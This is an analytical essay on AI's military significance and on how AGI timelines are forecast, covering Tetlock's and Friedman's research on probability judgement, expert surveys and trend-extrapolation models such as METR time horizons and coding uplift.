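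Armed forces already use AI for much of the work that supports military decisions. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and put together strike packages. Staff officers have traditionally done this work, which can greatly influence a commander's choices. Using AI for it does not settle whether a machine could decide when a war was worth fighting or when to stop.

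Opinion within the profession varies widely. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments at the US Army War College found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about terrain and remembering things over long periods. These are faults of particular models that engineers may correct, whereas Hunter and Bowen describe a permanent barrier. Pfaff (2026) takes a middle position in *Fighting with Data*, arguing that AI changes how people and machines share the thinking in a headquarters as well as speeding up the old process. At the other extreme, Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of a war, and that any country that insists on human supervision will lose. This prediction assumes that AGI has already been achieved, so it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive.

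### Fast change without a date

Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, strongly distrusts long-range prediction, yet he expects AI to change the world quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he compared its arrival to the replacement of feudalism by the market. Nobody in 1500 could have foreseen how that change would affect families, cities, public health and the power of states over the next two centuries. He thought AI would have effects on a similar scale in "perhaps less than a decade", and that people today could not predict them any better.

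A sceptic about prediction can still expect transformative AI soon, as Danzig does. His position is consistent as long as he doubts only that the consequences of AI can be predicted. But his timeline of a decade is a bold forecast, and nobody will be able to score it because he gave no probability.

Danzig is also sceptical about the idea of AGI itself. He calls AI "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some things and slowly at others, and he does not expect AGI to arrive like a Messiah and sweep everything else away. He worries that officials will use AGI as an excuse for delay. When he pressed the Pentagon in the 1990s to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg helped him by telling them that no such vaccine was coming. Danzig sees the same temptation to wait in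 cybersecurity, where AI can already find weaknesses in software. Whoever uses a new model first can repair their own systems or break into an opponent's, but the advantage disappears once others catch up.

Teddy Collins, one of Danzig's interviewers, had seen a different problem when he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, but then give the example of a process it might speed up by 30% within eighteen months. Danzig agreed that this was also a problem. People who refuse to consider dramatic forecasts are assuming that change will be small, even if they think they are avoiding speculation.

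Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities in Biden's Pentagon, said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AI might keep improving without any moment when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. Because people tend to stop calling something AI once machines can do it, he could imagine people still arguing about it fifteen years later. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the AGI threshold "potentially unknowable", though they expect AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not anyone crosses it.

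This objection is strong against headlines such as "AGI by 2030" but weak against forecasts of milestones that people can check. Forecasters introduced narrower milestones partly to avoid the problem, with only some success. For example, whether a company has reached the Automated Coder milestone depends on which of two sacrifices it would rather make, and outsiders may have trouble finding that out.

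Horowitz also distinguishes between inventing a technology and adopting it. During the Biden administration he helped run Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Moving about 0.05% of the defence budget to pay for its first stage took more than forty briefings to Congress. In the same conversation Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that the Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspected that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but that they may be right about how long they will take to design and build the aircraft. An accurate AI forecast could therefore still mislead an air force about when it would face a new weapon.

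### What AGI would do for an army

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says he isn't equipped to judge how likely AGI is in the near future. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he instead asks how much AGI would help in war, and concludes that its advantages would be real but limited and easy to overstate.

He begins with superior intelligence. Armies learn to be unpredictable, and even a perfect intelligence can't outguess an opponent who chooses at random. When Germany defeated France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but it also took a huge risk. If the French and British had recognized the plan sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

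This point has limits, because a defender's randomness doesn't offset an attacker's better weapons. In the example of the two roads, if the defender guards one at random, the attacker has a 50% chance of choosing the unguarded one. Now suppose AGI designs weapons that let the attacker break through on the guarded road half the time. The attacker's chance of success rises to 75%, although the defender is as unpredictable as before.

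Weisiger answers that better weapons prompt countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have met drones with jamming and netting. The intense firepower of modern war would also destroy AI-controlled equipment so fast that its owner would have to replace it constantly, and nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a state's vital interests. Victory in battle also doesn't guarantee political success. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power. Weisiger expects people to resist an occupier more if they suspect they are hearing AI propaganda.

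Weisiger thinks AGI could outperform people most clearly in cyberwar, but even there he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because armies can disconnect critical systems from outside networks. Sulmeyer (2026), however, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that past cyberattacks have lacked strategic effects mainly because of a shortage of experts, which AI will ease. If he is right, the modest results of cyberattacks in Ukraine are a poor guide to what much larger numbers of capable AI attackers could do.

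CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reaches conclusions close to Weisiger's, though it assumes that AGI exists or is about to. It argues that the country possessing AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compared well with the alternatives. It lists economic growth as one way to do this, which Weisiger's battlefield examples largely leave out. Horowitz also stresses growth, arguing that a general-purpose technology such as electricity strengthens an army directly, through new equipment, and indirectly, by making the country richer. AGI might therefore make little difference in the first battle but a large one over twenty years.

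Someone who expects AGI very soon can also doubt that it would overturn the military balance. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. The opponent could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, he says, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

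Many people treat when AGI will arrive and what effects it will have as one question. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and cause an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought." The people Webster calls sprinters believe that AGI is imminent and that the first country to get it will keep its lead, probably for good. Faster progress on software tasks is much stronger evidence for an early date than for a permanent lead, which also depends on how quickly rivals catch up, how well armies absorb new tools and what nuclear weapons continue to deter.

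## The case for putting numbers on the future

Most people who comment on world affairs, like Danzig on AI, discuss the future without stating probabilities, so nobody can check afterwards how accurate they were. In the 1980s, Tetlock saw that hardly any American specialist on the Soviet Union had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet hawks and doves soon said the reforms fitted what they had believed all along. He began asking experts for probabilities. His results persuaded many people that political forecasting was hopeless, but they also led to the research that forecasters now cite to defend their work.

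### Experts against simple rules

Over about two decades, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Experts typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three the same chance. The experts were overconfident and expected the status quo to change more often than it did. They also did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

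The success of the simple rules counts against the view that political forecasting is futile. A rule can't beat guessing unless events follow some pattern, so part of the future was predictable and the experts had failed to predict it. Many readers remember only the comparison with chance, which Tetlock illustrated with a joke about a chimpanzee throwing darts.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to distinguish hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea, from foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes forecast clearly better, though still less accurately than the best statistical models. The experts also easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing on each topic, so knowledge was of some use.

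Some of Tetlock's findings should worry anyone who forecasts AI. Accuracy fell towards chance when experts forecast about five years ahead, and hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality. An AI researcher with one favourite theory of progress, whether it predicts rapid gains or a coming halt, resembles these hedgehogs.

### The Good Judgment Project

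In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a series of tournaments in which research teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast such things as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, how fast China's economy would grow in a given quarter and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. IARPA worded each question precisely enough for judges to settle the answer later, but it did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models.

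The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and left others to work alone. They also gave a random selection of volunteers an hour of online training in how to look up base rates (how often similar events have happened before), extend trends from data and watch for common biases. The trained volunteers did better, and because they had been chosen at random, the organizers could attribute the improvement to the training.

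At the end of each year they named the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters. The superforecasters mostly kept their lead over the other volunteers in later years, which is strong evidence of skill, because a lead that came from luck alone would not last. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, there is a good chance that one will get ten heads, but that person's next ten tosses will be ordinary. The superforecasters were fairly good with numbers and well informed about foreign affairs, though often not specialists in the subject of a question. They took ideas from many places and adapted their approach to each problem, much as Tetlock's foxes had done.

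The project won the competition by pooling its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moving the combined figure further from 50%. The last step makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose three forecasters all start at 50%, and each then learns a separate fact that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would be at about 93%. Real forecasters share much of their information, so the right adjustment is smaller.

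The volunteers as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. On average, they made their forecasts only 76 days before the question closed, so the tournament is good evidence that people can forecast politics over months but does little to refute Radical Skepticism about long-range forecasting. Since then, Tetlock has scored 25-year forecasts, and superforecasters have made some large errors about AI.

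### What rounding loses

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that the exact figures mean anything, since a person who says 70% may mean only "probably". Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. If the difference between 70% and 80% meant nothing, replacing both with the same figure would not make the forecasts less accurate.

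The researchers rounded the forecasts to match the vocabulary of intelligence reports. The phrase "we judge that" means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides the scale from 0 to 100% into two bands. Analysts who use low, moderate and high confidence to express likelihood divide it into three. American guidelines from 2015 define seven bands of unequal width, such as "remote", "even chance" and "almost certain". The researchers moved each forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. With two bands, for example, a forecast of 98% becomes 75%. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0625.

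| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Rise in error with seven official phrases | Rise with three bands | Rise with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

*The rises are medians across questions.*

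Every group lost accuracy with two or three bands, and the best forecasters lost the most. The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. Their score on the median question was only 0.032, so a modest increase more than doubled it.

The seven official phrases raised the error far less, by under 1% for most groups. The study is therefore strong evidence against "we judge that" but only modest evidence against a short list of well-defined phrases. Friedman and colleagues argue that even small gains are worthwhile because governments make so many such judgements.

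The results also don't justify taking every percentage point seriously. By the researchers' deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about eleven bands of probability, each roughly nine points wide. When ordinary volunteers gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, rounding to seven equal bands slightly improved their typical score. The gap between a 37% and a 38% chance of AGI by some date is therefore too small to read much into, but the gap between 30% and 50% could well be meaningful if the forecaster has a good record.

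The ability to use a fine scale seems to come mainly from practice. People who had trained, worked in teams or answered more questions benefited more from precise numbers, although a longer record also makes small losses easier to detect. Education and numeracy test scores made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for each person's accuracy. An intelligence agency might therefore gain more from training its existing analysts than from hiring mathematicians.

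### "A fair chance"

The rounding study assumed that readers knew which band each phrase meant, which gave verbal forecasts an advantage they often lack in practice. Friedman opens *War and Chance* with a case in which readers didn't know what a phrase meant. Early in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his most senior military advisers, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They replied that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

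General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. He had meant the phrase as a warning, like a grade of C. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, recalled reading it that way, but the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". The invasion's supporters quoted the phrase in their briefings, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion failed, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

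Gray told his story about fifteen years after the invasion, so hindsight may have coloured it. McNamara understood the warning but went along with the plan because he thought the United States would get no better opportunity to remove Castro. A figure of 30% would have prevented the misunderstanding, but the invasion might still have gone ahead.

Friedman's main argument is that nobody can support a policy without believing that its chance of success is high enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. As in the earlier umbrella example, the chance must exceed the cost divided by the benefit, so anyone who supports spending $1 billion in the hope of a result worth $4 billion has in effect judged the chance of success to be above 25%. People who don't state the number are still making that judgement, but their colleagues can't question it.

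Officials often compare options instead of estimating how likely each is to succeed. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who told Barack Obama in 2009 that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". This would have been true whether the soldiers raised the chance of success from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. A president might decide that the second improvement justified sending them but the first did not.

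The argument shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not that anyone knows the right ones. Support for the $1 billion operation implies only that its backers put the chance of success somewhere between 25% and 100%. Planners often need only a rough estimate, but they do need one, because a measure that makes sense at a 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years may waste money at 0.1%.

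In a 2019 review of Friedman's book, a CIA analyst using the pen name Charles Heard objected that it neglects politics. He wrote that officials compare options because they seldom get to reopen a whole policy. They also work amid rivalries, earlier commitments and domestic pressure, so a careful estimate can help them decide but won't settle the matter. The hunt for bin Laden supports Heard's point. Obama heard estimates that pointed to roughly a two-thirds chance that bin Laden was in the compound, but he treated the question as fifty-fifty. Unlike Kennedy, he had numerical estimates, though nobody had shown him how to combine them.

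### How well officials judge

If every decision rests on a judgement of likelihood, it matters how well officials make those judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials attending advanced military colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and between 2015 and 2023 they made 63,130 judgements about claims such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined."

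When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

The statements the officials thought likely were true more often than the ones they thought unlikely, but overconfidence cancelled out the value of this knowledge. The expected score for the statements they put at 90% was (0.90 − 0.58)² + 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.346. If they had said 60% instead, they would have scored about 0.244 with the same knowledge.

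Friedman also gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text explaining how overconfident earlier groups had been, which they spent about two minutes on. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't seen the text, and nearly all of the improvement came from stating less extreme probabilities. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, though still worse than answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may have faded within a week.

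Officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Advisers may therefore overestimate the chance of AGI by 2035 if a minister asks only whether it will arrive by then, and underestimate it if the minister asks only whether it won't. Asking for the chances of arrival in several periods at once would reduce the problem.

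Friedman's study measured quick answers to a low-stakes survey, so it can't show how often governments go wrong when they take their time. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Most of Friedman's questions also concerned present facts. Only 2,546 of the answers were forecasts, and although these were even more overconfident, the questions may have been harder. People who set quizzes may also favour surprising facts, which would make any group look overconfident.

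Both sides can use these results. *What Do We Really Know* (2025), an essay in the same issue of the journal, calls the future "unknowable" as people live through it and cites Friedman's findings to urge more humility. Forecasters agree about the humility, but would add that Friedman could measure and reduce the officials' overconfidence only because the officials had stated their beliefs in a form he could score. An official who dismisses AI timelines on instinct is using the same kind of intuition that did so badly in the surveys.

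### Events that happen only once

Many people accept probabilities for coin tosses and car accidents but doubt that they mean anything for an event with no precedent. John Stuart Mill thought such figures worthless unless they came from a large body of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some questions "we simply do not know". His examples included whether there would be a European war and when a new invention would become obsolete, and he would probably have said the same about transformative AI.

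Forecasters use "probability" to mean how strongly a person believes something. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known version of this idea in 1954, defining probability by the choices a person would make. The critics are right if probability instead means how often something happens in a long series of trials, because nobody can rerun the 2030s and count how often AGI appears.

Suppose someone can choose between two bets, one that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. Most people would bet on AGI if only one ball were red, and on the ball if 99 were. At some number in between, the person would be equally happy with either bet. If that number is 30, their probability for AGI by 2035 is 30%. This probability has a clear meaning even though the event can't be repeated.

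This approach also explains why such beliefs should obey the rules of arithmetic. A person who gives a 60% chance to AGI arriving by 2035, and also a 60% chance to its not arriving by then, should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The tickets cost $120 together, but only one can win, so the buyer loses $20 whatever happens, which is a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs.

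However, the arithmetic doesn't show whether the beliefs are sensible. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 1% chance and no AGI by then a 99% chance is as consistent as someone who says 90% and 10%. Friedman accepts this limit, writing that people can use the theory to decide how to act on their beliefs but not how to form them, especially about matters as complicated and secretive as world politics.

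Evidence should eventually bring such people into agreement, but it may take a long time. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both see a result that is four times as likely if AGI is near as it would be otherwise. The first should move to about 4% and the second to 80%. After many such results, each independent of the others, the two would end up agreeing. But there may be few clear results before AGI arrives, and the two may also disagree about how much each one proves.

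They can also disagree about which past cases to learn from. Transformative AI in the next decade looks very unlikely to someone who compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, since there have been only two in about ten thousand years. It looks much more likely to someone who compares it with technologies that attracted fast-growing investment and kept meeting their targets. Neither comparison is plainly wrong, and subjective probability theory has no rule for choosing between them.

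Forecasters can point out that every question in the Good Judgment Project was also about a single event, such as Russia's 2012 presidential election. The forecasts still contained real information when the researchers scored hundreds of them together, so a forecaster can be good at predicting a type of event even if each event happens only once. This is a good answer to Mill, but it is weaker for AI, because transformative AI has at best distant precedents, unlike elections, which have many close ones.

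The historian A. W. Purdue, reviewing Friedman's book for *Times Higher Education*, also pointed out that a calculation can't include threats nobody has thought of. A forecaster can set aside some probability for surprises, as the earlier example timeline did by leaving 25% for "later dates or never", but the size of that share is a guess. Subjective probability gives a number a clear meaning and lets others check it for consistency, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should trust that number.

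### Whether numbers breed false confidence

Even a meaningful number might do harm if people took it too seriously. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, warned that numerical estimates convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". American intelligence agencies gave a similar reason in 2007 for keeping numbers out of an estimate on Iraq. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the claim on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

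In one experiment, participants read about possible operations, such as a raid to free American aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that special forces were "very likely" to rescue them if so. Others read the same account with "65%" and "80%" in place of those words. If numbers created false confidence, the participants who saw them should have been keener to attack and less willing to wait for more information.

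Numbers had the opposite effect, when they had any. In a group of 199 officials who saw only the raid, average support on a seven-point scale fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and willingness to delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also reduced support among the online participants. In the main group of 208 officials, who read about three different operations, numbers made no significant difference to support overall.

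The researchers couldn't tell whether people who saw numbers had thought harder about the risks or merely disliked acting on a figure. One possible explanation is that numbers can be multiplied. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there, and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

The results were less favorable to numbers when people had to produce the probabilities themselves. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 questions about foreign affairs and were randomly assigned to answer in percentages or choose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers narrowed the gap but did not remove it. People who answered in percentages chose more extreme values, and those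 confident answers accounted for most of the gap.

The weakest participants accounted for much of the gap. Among those who scored better than the median, the difference between percentages and phrases was not statistically significant. This helps reconcile the experiment with the rounding study, in which percentages did better than phrases. The tournament's volunteers had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year and many had trained, while the task was new to most of the officials in the experiment. Beginners may well be better off with a short list of phrases until they have learned how often they are wrong.

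For AI, this suggests that officials who read a careful forecast are less of a worry than people who make up their own figures without practice or feedback. But the officials in the raid experiment saw several probabilities, along with a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A minister who reads "AGI by 2030" in a newspaper sees a single date and no warning, and may react differently.

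## How AI timeline forecasts are calculated

Readers can't judge a forecast such as "AGI by 2030" without knowing how it was made. Some forecasters ask experts, while others measure something that is growing and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts put AGI at about 2050, while Kokotajlo's model of coding trends put the Automated Coder at about 2028. Both dates depend heavily on a few assumptions that don't appear in headlines.

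### Computing power and past attempts

For several years the best-known calculation was the biological-anchors model, which compares computers with brains. Ajeya Cotra published it in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using three reference points: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation natural selection performed in producing brains. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues recount that by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040 because algorithms had improved faster than she expected. Analysts who put newer data into models of this kind get dates around 2030.

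The result depends on the assumption that a machine with as much computation as a brain would be about as capable. Nobody has shown this, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. An error in the estimate shifts the predicted date less when computing power grows faster. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, if the computation required is a thousand times higher than estimated, the predicted date moves five years later. If computing power doubled only every two years, the date would move twenty years later.

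Other forecasters ignore the technology and look only at how long people have been trying to build it. Tom Davidson adapted a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event that may never have happened. In its simplest form, after *n* failed attempts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines for about 70 years. If each year counts as one failed attempt, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

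Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in the computation used for the largest training runs counts as an attempt, and that there have been fifteen so far. If that computation grows fourfold each year, the next ten years would add six more attempts, and the change in definition alone would raise the chance to 6/22, or 27%. Davidson's more elaborate versions give central dates from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending largely on how an attempt is defined.

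### Asking researchers

In a survey, each researcher gives a few points on a probability curve, such as the year by which a milestone has a 10% or a 50% chance of arriving. The organizers combine the curves and report the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. The answers change a great deal with the wording of the questions.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task can presumably do every occupation too, and there should be no such gap.

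The questionnaire told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption can explain the gap only if many of them ignored the instruction. Sarma and colleagues lean towards this explanation, writing that full automation requires deployment as well as ability. Respondents may also have pictured different things. The 774 people who answered the automation question had first given dates for replacing truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may think full automation is further away than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

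*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within about 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

The format of the question also affects the forecast. Organizers can fix the years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is it in 10 years?") or fix the probabilities and ask for years ("In how many years will the chance be 10%?"). Consistent answers would produce the same curve in both formats, but respondents' answers differ. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the size of this effect in the 2023 survey as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift a forecast date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

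Forecasts also use the same abbreviation for different milestones. In the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), "human-level machine intelligence" meant machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a lower bar than outperforming humans at every task, but both milestones are abbreviated as HLMI. Sarma and colleagues correctly describe the 2047 date as the forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task, but elsewhere attach it to machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

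Surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing, provided the organizers repeat the same question. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Odd wording can't easily explain these changes, because both surveys used the same wording, although different people may have answered.

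### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) tries to define the milestone more precisely. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, and it asked them about AGI between April 20 and May 11. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

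Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters on the panel also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't reach agreement this century. A reader can include that chance by multiplying each later figure by 0.8.

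| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the overall median falls in about 2057 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

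This is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give chances of 50%, 80% and 100% that AGI arrives this century, and chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. Calculating the panel's exact figure would require the individual answers.

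The institute lets the panel decide whether AGI has arrived, so it does not need to design a test that covers every profession. But the forecast date is then the date of the panel's decision, which could come years after a system first meets the definition if panellists argue about it, as Horowitz expects people to do.

An earlier question, which also relied on a panel's later judgment, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that the institute had reported these shares as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so an answer of 23% doesn't mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question asks for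 a probability directly, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Forecasting websites offer a quicker way to collect opinions. On Metaculus, which combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site needs conditions that a judge can check, and Sarma and colleagues note that these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, which makes the forecast earlier. In markets where people bet money, prices can also understate the chance of distant events. If savings earn 5% a year, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 38 cents today. Someone certain of winning that dollar would pay no more than 38 cents for the bet, so its price would look like a 38% chance.

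### Extending the time-horizon trend

Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project based its model on METR's time horizons. In the simplest version of the method, the forecaster counts the doublings still needed and multiplies by the time each one takes:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey, the longest 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. That month, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about one year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double a little over ten times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this would take about 42 months, until the autumn of 2029.

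Both the doubling time and the required horizon are uncertain. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time for 50% horizons was about seven months, and at that rate the same calculation gives the spring of 2032. The required horizon is largely a guess. Kokotajlo had set it at three years but lowered it after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and that change alone brought the date forward by about six months. In December he had wondered whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. Those two horizons are ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at four months per doubling.

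His median in April was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than steady doubling suggests, mainly because he expected the doublings to speed up. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the remaining ten or so would take about 27 months instead of 42. All later doublings, however many there were, would fit into the next 13 months. The AI Futures Project argues that something like this must happen eventually, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

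That argument doesn't show when the doubling will start to speed up. Horizons could double at a steady rate for another decade first. In December, switching to steady doubling made Kokotajlo's date five years later, 2034, although the faster doubling rate of recent models moved it earlier again, to 2030.

### The coding-uplift calculation

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project turned to a quantity that it hoped would depend less on these guesses. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate only the excess above one. An uplift of 1.25x has an excess of 0.25, and after one doubling of the excess it becomes 1.5x. The time left until the Automated Coder is then:

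months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

| Uplift now | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months left | Date |
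|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2x** | **20x** | **5 months** | **21** | **May 2028** |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |

*Kokotajlo's median estimates are in bold. Each other row changes one of them.*

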